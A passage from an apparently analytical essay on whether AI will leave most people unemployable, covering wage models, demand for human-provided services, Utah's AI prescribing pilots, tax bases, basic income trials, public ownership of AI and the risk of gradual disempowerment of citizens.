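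In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he said more plainly that people keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. He named two such limits, the supply of computing power and legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centres use, and he favoured the restrictions. His case for plentiful jobs therefore depends partly on a policy that governments might not adopt.

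### The case for wages below subsistence

The opposite conclusion comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Barnett used it to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He started from a standard equation for the output of an economy,

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ,

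where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is

wage = *a* *A* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ.

Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as *L* rises. AI that can do anything a worker can do counts as more labour, so building a lot of it lowers wages unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate.

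For illustration, suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 representing land, which is in fixed supply. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also multiplies by 100, they fall by only 37 percent. Technology would then need to make the economy about 1.6 times as productive to return wages to their original level.

An economy with a hundred times as many researchers and engineers could plausibly manage that. Barnett accepted this and thought wages might hold steady or rise for many years after AGI, but he expected them to fall eventually because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the fixed supply of land and energy would push wages down, as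 scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

In those days wages could not stay below subsistence for long, since hunger reduced the number of workers, which pushed wages up again. AI would remove that floor, because a machine needs only energy and maintenance. A machine that drew 100 watts, about as much as a human body uses, would use 1.5 cents of electricity an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity were its only cost, a person who worked half as fast could earn less than a cent an hour.

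Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These odds already account for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer people. In rich countries, even a wage well above bare subsistence would be too low for many people to live on, so the chance of mass unemployability should be somewhat higher than his figures. Still, one in three within 20 years is much less than Lin's "very likely", unless Lin meant a longer period. The 30,000-year calculation is also weak support for a forecast about 2125, because it shows that progress must stop eventually but not that it will stop soon.

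Barnett pointed out that comparative advantage shows that two parties gain by specialising and trading, but not how much each gains. A person with a comparative advantage in drawing portraits may earn a fortune or less than the price of a meal. Smith would not deny this, and Barnett agreed that wages could stay high for years. They differ mainly over what will limit AI. Human work stays valuable if the limit is chips, which people don't compete for, but if it is land and energy, which people also need, AI can outbid them.

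### Two models of full automation

Economists have built this disagreement into mathematical models. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a set of tiny tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In its model, people can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises exponentially. A new job only combines these tasks in a new way, so machines can do it once they can do all its tasks. The economy needs every kind of task, and extra output of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

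Wages in the model depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. If there is enough machinery to do the work of ten people for every actual person, and machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the machinery supplies 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 units of work per task, while people supply 1 / 0.2 = 5 units for each remaining task. People are the bottleneck, so they are well paid. At 95 percent, machines supply 10.5 units per task and people could supply 20. Some people then have to do work that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to the price of a machine that does the same amount of work. The turning point is 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent.

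Wages start falling before the turning point. In Korinek and Suh's example with this much machinery and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another, wages climb until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. Workers in this economy would have good reason to feel safe until shortly before the drop.

They simulated four paths.

| Path | Automation | Wages |
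|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks each year, never reaching all of them | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, leaving a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

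In Korinek and Suh's simulations, "collapse" means that the wage falls by 64 percent, from about 1.40 units to 0.50. A worker who started on $60,000 a year would end on about $21,000, in an economy growing by 18 percent a year. The exact figure depends on the values they chose, but nothing in the model pushes wages to zero.

On the fourth path, whether someone becomes permanently unemployable can depend on their age. If wages collapse in the third year and recover in the ninth, a 25-year-old still has most of a career left, but a 60-year-old may never work again.

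Korinek and Suh also tried adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output. Wages then eventually fall, even on the business-as-usual path. They peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. Automated research pushes wages up, because faster technical progress raises the returns to everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show which would be larger.

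The second model comes from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo is a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025. He assumed that AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power is finite at any moment but grows without limit. He distinguished bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and logistics are likely bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality are probably supplementary.

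In this economy, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes with people working alongside it, and output grows as fast as computing power. A person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace her, or below it if she does supplementary work. This is the same wage formula as before, with calculations in place of machine-hours. Some supplementary jobs stay entirely human because so many people want to do them that pay is too low for automation to be worth its cost.

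Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cited estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the higher figure would perform about 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of the combined computing power.

Yet Restrepo also proved that workers' total pay can't end up lower than before AGI. If it were lower, a group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Some workers could still earn less, since the proof covers only the total. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in a real zone without AI would need land, minerals and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

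His result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models measure the change in wages from different starting points. Restrepo compared full automation with an economy that has no computing power, in which people do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage when machines do every task also equals the wage when they do none. Today's wages are higher because machines have taken over some tasks and made the remaining human ones more valuable. In their simulations, the starting wage is 2.8 times the level without machines. Workers could therefore earn as much as they would without machines, as Restrepo concluded, and still lose nearly two-thirds of their present pay.

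When Restrepo added scientific work, he let AI improve technology as well as produce goods. His equation then implies that wages rise as technology improves, though more slowly than output. This result is the best theoretical support for Smith's optimism. It means machine time can become more valuable even as it becomes more plentiful, at least until land or energy runs short.

How suddenly people lose pay depends on what limits automation. Restrepo found that if computing power is scarce, workers move gradually out of each automated task and their pay changes smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a worker's pay drops abruptly once AI can do the last of their tasks.

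### Low pay, a small share and no job

A falling labour share and mass unemployment can each occur without the other, though people often treat the first as proof of the second. In the invented economy below, output per worker grows tenfold and everyone who wants a job has one.

| | Output per worker | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | $60,000 | 60% |
| Wages rise slowly | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
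| Wages stand still | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | 6% |
| Wages collapse | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | 0.5% |

Workers lose most of their share of income in all three outcomes, but they become unemployable only in the last. A fall in the labour share from 60 to 10 percent would therefore not be enough to show that Lin was right.

Neither model includes unemployment. Wages fall until everyone has work, and people are jobless only if they refuse the wage or the law forbids paying it. In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, national output is 32 percent higher by 2030, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and employment shifts towards other occupations, where wages grow faster. That would be a serious loss for office workers, but it is far from making them permanently unemployable.

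Low wages also need not make people poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predicted in *Life after work* (2025) that wages might collapse while most people became much better off, because they would have other income.

### Work people want from people

The wage formula assumes that the customer doesn't care who did the work. If a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying, a machine can't supply that part, however fast it runs. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for two decades, but fans still follow human tournaments. A believer may likewise want a person, rather than a machine, to hear their confession.

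The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defined it as goods and services for which a person's involvement is part of the value. In *What will be scarce?*, he argued that the sector would grow as AI made other things cheap. Farming lost workers partly because people who can afford enough food spend extra income on other things. Imas cited research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attributed more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

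Imas also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints whose descriptions credited AI with varying amounts of the work. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to that of an AI-made one. Bidders seemed to feel that someone could always produce more of the AI's work.

The experiment is a good test of what collectors pay for rarity but a poor guide to most relational work. Patients, for example, don't value nurses for being one of a kind. Imas's example of Starbucks is closer to ordinary employment. The company automated more of its work and cut cafe staff, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay. But this is one company's judgement about today's machines, and it could provide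 comfortable seats without hiring more baristas.

Philip Trammell, another economist, disputed Imas's use of history. Rich people have long spent more than poor people on human performers, he wrote, and people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Yet the share of spending that goes to performers is close to zero, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI would speed up such inventions, so what billionaires buy today may be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are as rich.

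Imas had already answered that the relational sector is much larger than the performing arts. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff, and spending on care and education has grown enormously. But until recently only people could do those jobs, so the growth in spending doesn't show whether customers wanted a person or had no alternative. How many of the jobs survive would depend on which it was.

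Restrepo expected many customers to choose AI over human workers. He imagined an AI therapist as good as the best human ones and available at any hour, and asked whether anyone would still insist on a person. He doubted that parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive for diagnosis and surgery, where people mostly want to get well, but less so for a nurse sitting with a frightened patient or a teacher whose approval matters to a child.

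The number of jobs also depends on how many customers one worker can serve. A singer can reach millions of listeners through recordings, so even strong demand for human music may support only a few thousand good incomes, and professional sport is similar. A childminder can look after only a handful of children, so care is a far better source of jobs than performance, worship or sport.

Even a firm preference for human workers may not last. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, whose work Korinek and Suh discuss, used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for humans after machines can do it as well or better, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They gave two reasons why these jobs might later disappear. Robot priests might become impossible to tell from human ones, so people who wanted a human priest could not be sure of getting one. And if AI judges proved clearly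 fairer than human judges, it might become hard to justify letting humans rule on people's liberty.

### Posts reserved by law

The law already reserves many tasks for people. For example, in most places only a licensed professional may prescribe medicine, however well a machine could do it. Such rules can keep people in work even after the wage formula implies they would be priced out, as long as governments keep the rules in place.

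Utah began changing this one in 2026. The state's Office of AI Policy may agree to adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Since January a company called Doctronic has used this arrangement to renew prescriptions by AI. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the system does things the law reserves for licensed professionals, such as making clinical judgements.

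A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). For each group of medicines, doctors check the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works by itself, and Dinsmore says that reviewers sample about 10 percent of its prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled drugs.

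So far the AI has done little by itself. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about two a day. Doctronic says its system agreed with human doctors 97 percent of the time.

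Other companies have gone further or into more sensitive areas. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines, and must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. In October Utah let Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions, for acne, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Supervision loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that a doctor checks a sample each week. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

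The state went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, though only for low-risk medicines. Doctors have resisted. By July, Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Eric Bressman (2026) called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Federal law may be another obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, pointed out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

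How doctors supervise the AI matters more for employment than the number of prescriptions so far. If Doctronic's AI handled 100,000 renewals in one group of medicines, doctors would check the first 1,250 and about a tenth of the others, or roughly 11,000, plus any cases the AI referred to a clinician. Doctors would remain responsible for the system but would spend much less time on renewals, so most of the people who do a job could lose it even if the law requires a person to supervise the work.

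Accountability may not require many people either. The Utah Department of Commerce says the state waived some licensing enforcement for Legion but did not waive any legal remedies for harmed patients. Someone must therefore be liable for mistakes, but one insured company can be liable for a million prescriptions. Jobs that a society reserves for people on principle are even scarcer. The United States has 535 members of Congress and about 7,400 state legislators.

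Protecting more jobs would become steadily more expensive. Korinek and Suh modelled a government that holds automation back to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their model, wages keep rising when they would otherwise have collapsed. The country loses very little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what it could have produced. A government under that pressure might prefer to allow automation and share out the proceeds, and a country that refused would fall far behind its neighbours.

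### How many jobs could remain

Imas put employment in the more relational parts of the American economy at nearly 50 million, about 30 percent of the 166 million people with jobs. If "almost all" means 95 percent, Lin would be right about the United States only if five-sixths of those jobs and every other job disappeared. The 50 million surely include accountants, cleaners and technicians whose company no customer is paying for. But even if only a third of the jobs depend on a person's presence, they amount to 10 percent of employment, twice the 5 percent that could remain under Lin's forecast.

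Whether customers could pay for these jobs depends on the size of the economy. At $60,000 each, wages for 50 million people would total $3 trillion a year, and wages for all 166 million would total about $10 trillion.

| Size of the economy | Share of income needed to employ 50 million | Share needed to employ 166 million |
|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion, roughly the United States today | 10% | 33% |
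| $300 trillion | 1% | 3.3% |

If the economy were ten times as large, 3.3 percent of income would be enough to employ all Americans at $60,000 a year. Most people could therefore have jobs even if consumers spent only a small share of their money on human service. This is a strong reason to doubt that full automation must leave almost everyone unemployable.

This depends on who has the money. If a few thousand owners of computing power receive most of the income, they would have to want an extraordinary number of teachers, cooks and nurses, because no one else could afford them. Wages of $60,000 would also buy less if AI had driven up the price of land and energy. Trammell may also be right that new products will take up nearly all the extra spending, in which case even 1 percent is too much to expect.

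Some customers want to be served by people, which makes "almost all" doubtful for rich countries for at least as long as nurses and teachers remain better company than machines. That preference protects workers less in the rest of the world, where most of them live. Imas warned that his argument fits rich economies best, because many poorer ones depend on making standard goods for rich countries. A shopper in Ohio never meets the garment worker in Bangladesh and will buy the cheaper shirt. If machines make that shirt, the worker will need customers nearer home, many of whom will have lost the same kind of job.

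## Living on government support

Lin expected people who can't earn a living to get their income from the state. Some would have other money, such as dividends or a relative's support. But most people own far too little to live on for decades, so his forecast implies that governments would support most of the population for most of their lives.

Governments already support retired people. The United States paid $1.57 trillion in Social Security benefits in fiscal 2025, mostly to retirees, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). A rich state can therefore support tens of millions of people who don't work. However, most of the money comes from taxes on workers, and in the future Lin forecasts, that revenue would shrink as the number of claimants grew.

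In the United States, the federal government would bear most of the burden. The states run unemployment insurance, but nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, and many still use the old computer systems that failed under the volume of claims during the pandemic. The federal government can borrow, but it would start from a large deficit. In fiscal 2026 it spent $7.40 trillion, including $1.36 trillion to service its debt, and took in $5.40 trillion, leaving a deficit of $1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Governments usually borrow most when many people are out of work, but the last five years are the only ones since the Second World War in which the U.S. deficit exceeded 5 percent of GDP while unemployment was below 5 percent, according to CBPP's *Federal Policymakers Should Raise Revenue to Address Fiscal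 and Investment Deficits* (2026).

### Taxes that depend on wages

Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion of the $5,235 billion that the federal government received in fiscal 2025, and payroll taxes another $1,748 billion. Together they made up 84 percent of the total. Investors and business owners pay some of the income tax, however. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attributed about a fifth of it to business and investment income, and estimated that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. Applying their fifth to the 2025 figures gives

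$1,748 billion + 0.8 × $2,656 billion ≈ $3,870 billion,

or 74 percent of receipts. This includes tax on pensions, which people earned by working. The corporate income tax raised only $452 billion, less than 9 percent. The pattern has continued. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, withheld taxes, most of which employers deduct from pay, made up $2,506 billion of the $3,137 billion collected in income and payroll taxes, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026).

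Profits would presumably rise as wages fell, but most rich countries tax income from capital less than income from work. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warned in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that governments are therefore wrong to assume that growth from AI will automatically bring in revenue. The table uses invented tax rates, 25 percent on labour income and 10 percent on capital income, to show how growth could fail to raise revenue.

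| Output | Labour share | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 trillion | 60% | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $6.1 trillion | 19% |
| $64 trillion | 60% | $9.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $12.2 trillion | 19% |
| $64 trillion | 10% | $1.6 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 11.5% |
| $32 trillion | 10% | $0.8 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 11.5% |

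In the third row, the economy doubles and most workers lose their pay, but revenue rises by only about a fifth. In the last row, AI replaces workers without adding to output, and the government loses two-fifths of its revenue.

ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, doubts that AI will destroy the tax base. It points out that labour's share of American income stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, even as technology changed enormously. This is a good reason not to expect a collapse in the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about the future Lin forecasts, because in all those decades people could still do a great deal that machines could not.

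### The price of $30,000 each

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost $8.1 trillion, about 1.5 times what the federal government collects in taxes. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) estimated fiscal 2026 receipts at $5.476 trillion, or 17.1 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion.

| Spending | Cost | Share of current GDP | Share if output doubles |
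|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 for every adult | $8.1 trillion | 25% | 13% |
| The same, plus all present federal spending | $15.5 trillion | 48% | 24% |
| $30,000 for half of those who now have jobs | $2.5 trillion | 8% | 4% |
| $60,000 for every adult | $16.2 trillion | 51% | 25% |

If AI doubled output, the government could pay everyone $30,000 and keep every existing programme for 24 percent of GDP, compared with the 23 percent it spends now. It could afford the payments if it found a way to tax the new output. But if it raised the payments in line with the economy, as in the last row, growth would not reduce their share of GDP. If it kept them at $30,000, its citizens would fall further behind the owners of AI every year.

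Growth may also arrive after the job losses. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put American growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Output would take more than 16 years to double at that rate, compared with about four years at the 18 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation.

The $8.1 trillion overstates what a basic income would cost today. The government could tax the $30,000 back from a well-paid programmer, and could stop paying Social Security to people who received as much from the basic income. But if almost nobody earned a wage, it could recover the money only from the owners of capital, and the net cost would be much closer to $8.1 trillion.

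### Replacing lost wages

The quickest way to support people who lose their jobs is to extend the insurance they already have. Unemployment insurance pays part of a worker's former wage, usually for up to 26 weeks. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed making longer benefits start automatically and uniformly across states when unemployment is high. Currently, extensions can come late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency laws. The framework cites evidence from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic that longer benefits did little to stop people from looking for work.

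This insurance doesn't cover some of the people AI has affected most so far, such as graduates who have never had a job and so have no former wage to replace. Anthropic therefore also suggested monthly payments for people who have used up their insurance and for people entering the workforce who have looked for a job and not found one. The payments would be higher for those who took jobs in fields short of staff, such as health care, education and child care.

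Wage insurance would help people who have to accept lower-paid jobs. If a clerk's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests that such schemes get more people back to work and pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Anthropic would start wage insurance now, along with tax credits for firms that move workers into different roles instead of dismissing them, and money for states that make it easier to enter licensed occupations.

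All these measures would help during the brief second jobs that Lin predicted, but much less afterwards. Wage insurance would not help someone whom no one will hire. Payments based on former wages would also become hard to defend. After ten years without work, a former lawyer would still receive several times as much as a former cleaner, although neither had any prospect of a job. Anthropic's answer is to move benefits gradually towards the same basic amount for everyone, which would nearly turn unemployment insurance into a basic income.

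Anthropic, whose researcher called permanent unemployability very likely, has fairly detailed plans for a bad recession. For lasting mass unemployment, however, the framework only lists possibilities, including a universal basic income and a public fund that owns shares in AI firms, and the company said it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." It also supported rules to slow displacement if disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt, as long as the rules applied to every firm.

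Anthropic would also use some of the gains from AI to pay for more teachers, nurses and other staff who work directly with people. This would blur Lin's distinction between having a job and depending on the state, because a teaching assistant on a public salary is employed even if a tax on AI pays for the post. Governments could keep many people employable this way if voters wanted the services enough to pay for them.

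### Basic income and the cash trials

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Officials would not have to decide who is unemployable, and a person who found a day's work would lose none of the payment. But the government would spend a lot on people who don't need it, and the same amount would not meet everyone's needs equally well. At $30,000 each, a couple gets $60,000, while a single mother of three gets $30,000 unless the scheme adds money for children.

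The best American evidence on how people respond to such payments comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund. Its researchers recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported how the payments affected work.

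The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients' income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, a loss of roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Most of the time this freed went to leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs, though some had hoped the money would let recipients hold out for better ones.

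So most people who could work kept working when they received a modest unconditional income. This result helps in estimating what a basic income would cost in today's economy, but it is very little help in predicting what would happen in Lin's future, in which people would have no work to keep. The $12,000 a year supplemented other income, and few recipients could have lived on it alone. They also knew that it would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been rash. Because the money went to only 1,000 people, it could not noticeably change rents, taxes or the wages employers offered, as payments to a whole country might.

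Retired people may be a better guide, since they have permanently stopped earning and many live mainly on money from the state. But they have savings, and most people think they earned their pensions over a lifetime of work. A 25-year-old who has never had a job wouldn't have those savings, and taxpayers would have less reason to sympathize. No trial has tested how people live when everyone around them is also permanently out of work.

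### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out which taxes would suit an economy without wages. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no part in the analysis. The two economists divided the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems also consume a growing share of resources.

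For the first stage they recommended taxing consumption. A shareholder who pays little income tax still buys food, houses and holidays. If the tax adds 25 percent to every price, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, as if the government had taken 20 percent of the money first. A consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on wages and on the wealth people already own. It therefore still raises money when wages have gone, and it doesn't discourage new investment.

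American consumers spend about 70 percent of GDP, or roughly $22 trillion. If they kept spending that much, a tax adding 25 percent to all prices would raise about $4.5 trillion, more than all federal taxes on labour raise now. The tax would also take back part of the support it funded, because a $30,000 basic income would buy only $24,000 worth of goods, so the payments would have to be larger to compensate.

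Many proposals would tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood accepted a tax on tokens that consumers pay when they use a chatbot, because that is an ordinary consumption tax. If a factory, its suppliers and its hauliers also paid it, the charges would add up along the chain and discourage firms from using AI even where it makes production cheaper. Taxes on robots or computing power have a similar drawback in the first stage, since they make it more expensive to build the machines that are meant to enrich everyone. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) goes further and rejects any tax on AI use, tokens, computing or automation, although it accepts that governments may need to rethink how they tax profits and consumption.

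In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large companies to help workers harmed by AI. One argument for introducing such a tax early is that, besides raising money, it would give firms a reason to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which found that steering technology this way can be worthwhile while redistribution is costly, but stops working once labour has lost most of its value. A robot tax might therefore delay the outcome Lin predicted, but could not reverse it.

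In the second stage, an AI system might run a company and reinvest everything in data centres and power stations. It would pay no wages, sell little to consumers and report hardly any profit, so today's taxes would raise little from it. Korinek and Lockwood compared taxing its capital to harvesting a growing stock, where taking too much leaves less for later and taking too little means people go without while the machines accumulate. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. AI capital worth $100 trillion would then yield $4 trillion a year, about half the cost of the $30,000 payments. If the capital grew by 20 percent a year before tax, it would grow by 16 percent after tax, and the revenue would double in less than five years.

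### Owning a share of AI

Governments could also own part of the AI industry through a sovereign wealth fund, a public fund that buys shares and pays some of the income to citizens. Alaska has run a fund like this with oil money for decades, and it paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Korinek and Lockwood explained that public ownership works partly as insurance. The shares should be worth much more if AI eliminates people's wages, and people will still have their wages if AI disappoints and the shares earn little.

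To pay out $8.1 trillion a year from returns of 4 percent, a public fund would need about $200 trillion, more than six times American GDP. A 10 percent stake in companies worth a total of $20 trillion would come to about $7,400 per adult and, at the same return, would pay each adult about $300 a year. A stake of that size could supplement other support but could replace it only if AI companies became many times more valuable than the whole economy is now.

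Governments could also give people the capital directly. A 2025 law created investment accounts for American children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts, first to young people entering work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. It would also let people add shares in AI companies to their accounts. It admits that the accounts grow too slowly to offset permanent job losses that come soon. If Lin's sequence began around 2028, someone who received an account now would have almost nothing in it by then.

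Some critics think these plans prepare for the wrong problem. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* reports that the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards does not expect AI to create a class of permanently idle Americans, but thinks the government should repair the safety net anyway. Faster unemployment insurance would be worth having in any recession, but the case for buying $200 trillion of shares depends much more on whether Lin is right.

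### Countries with no AI companies

The United States could at least try to tax the companies that replaced its workers, but Bangladesh could not easily tax American or Chinese firms whose machines replaced its garment workers. Most people live in countries with no large AI company, and only 52 percent of the world's population has any form of social protection today, as Anthropic notes.

In a country that produces $3,000 per person a year, giving everyone even $5 a day would take about 60 percent of output, before any spending on schools or other services. Paying the same amount to the roughly four billion people who now have no social protection would cost rich countries $7.3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of American GDP. Official aid from rich countries came to about $200 billion in 2024, less than a thirtieth of that. A country in which every citizen had $30,000 could afford to be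 much more generous, but its voters would have to agree to it.

The Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share the gains from AI, expects most countries' tax revenues to be at risk. Its paper *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax on profits that rises with a company's profitability, building on the minimum tax that governments negotiated through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A global minimum gives companies less reason to move profits to tax havens. For Bangladesh to get a share, governments would also have to agree to divide the money by where people live or where customers are. The countries with the AI companies would lose most from such a rule, and it would raise little unless they took part.

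Poorer countries could tax AI services that foreign firms sold to their citizens, though this would raise little if the citizens had no income. They might raise more by charging for land, copper or sunshine, since an economy building billions of robots and vast numbers of data centres would need minerals and energy. Cheap AI could also bring good medical advice and teaching to villages without doctors or enough teachers. But a country's mineral wealth does not depend on how many people it has to support, and a densely populated country with few resources would still depend on foreigners' goodwill.

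### Citizens the state doesn't need

Even a rich state would need a reason to keep supporting people who can't work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes. They can strike or refuse to pay taxes, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

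AI could remove each of these restraints. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose little by neglecting schools or ignoring a strike. Automated surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it began, and machines would not refuse to break it up. Elections might continue, but a government that broke its promises would have less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compared this situation to that of rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments don't depend on taxing their citizens, they can keep power by paying off the elite and the army.

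Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. In their view, powerful people invest in schools, hospitals and roads largely because a productive population makes them richer. Once AI produces the wealth, that motive disappears, and a basic income would leave citizens dependent on people who no longer gain anything from supporting them. Drago and Laine wanted AI that keeps individuals economically useful, along with stronger democratic institutions, so that people would keep some power.

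Norway is an obvious counterexample, with huge oil revenues, a fund that invests them for the public, and one of the world's most generous welfare states. Drago and Laine credit its strong institutions, which predate the oil. Existing democracies might likewise keep their democratic habits when their money begins to come from AI. But Norway still taxes its people's work and needs them to run the country, so it has never been without the dependence on citizens that Kulveit and colleagues consider important.

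Democracies also support people whose work they don't need. Retired people don't strike, and few could fight, but they vote in large numbers, so politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, a party that promised to cut them would presumably lose badly. This is a good argument as long as elections decide who holds power. Kulveit and colleagues worried about a later time when elections no longer decided this, when owners of AI could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and when force no longer depended on human soldiers.

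Supporting everyone would also become more affordable. If output were ten times as large, $30,000 for every American adult would take about 2.5 percent of it. A ruling group with only a slight preference for keeping people fed and housed might well pay that to avoid trouble. The danger is greater with land and energy. AI needs them too, so its owners would have to give up something valuable to leave them for people.

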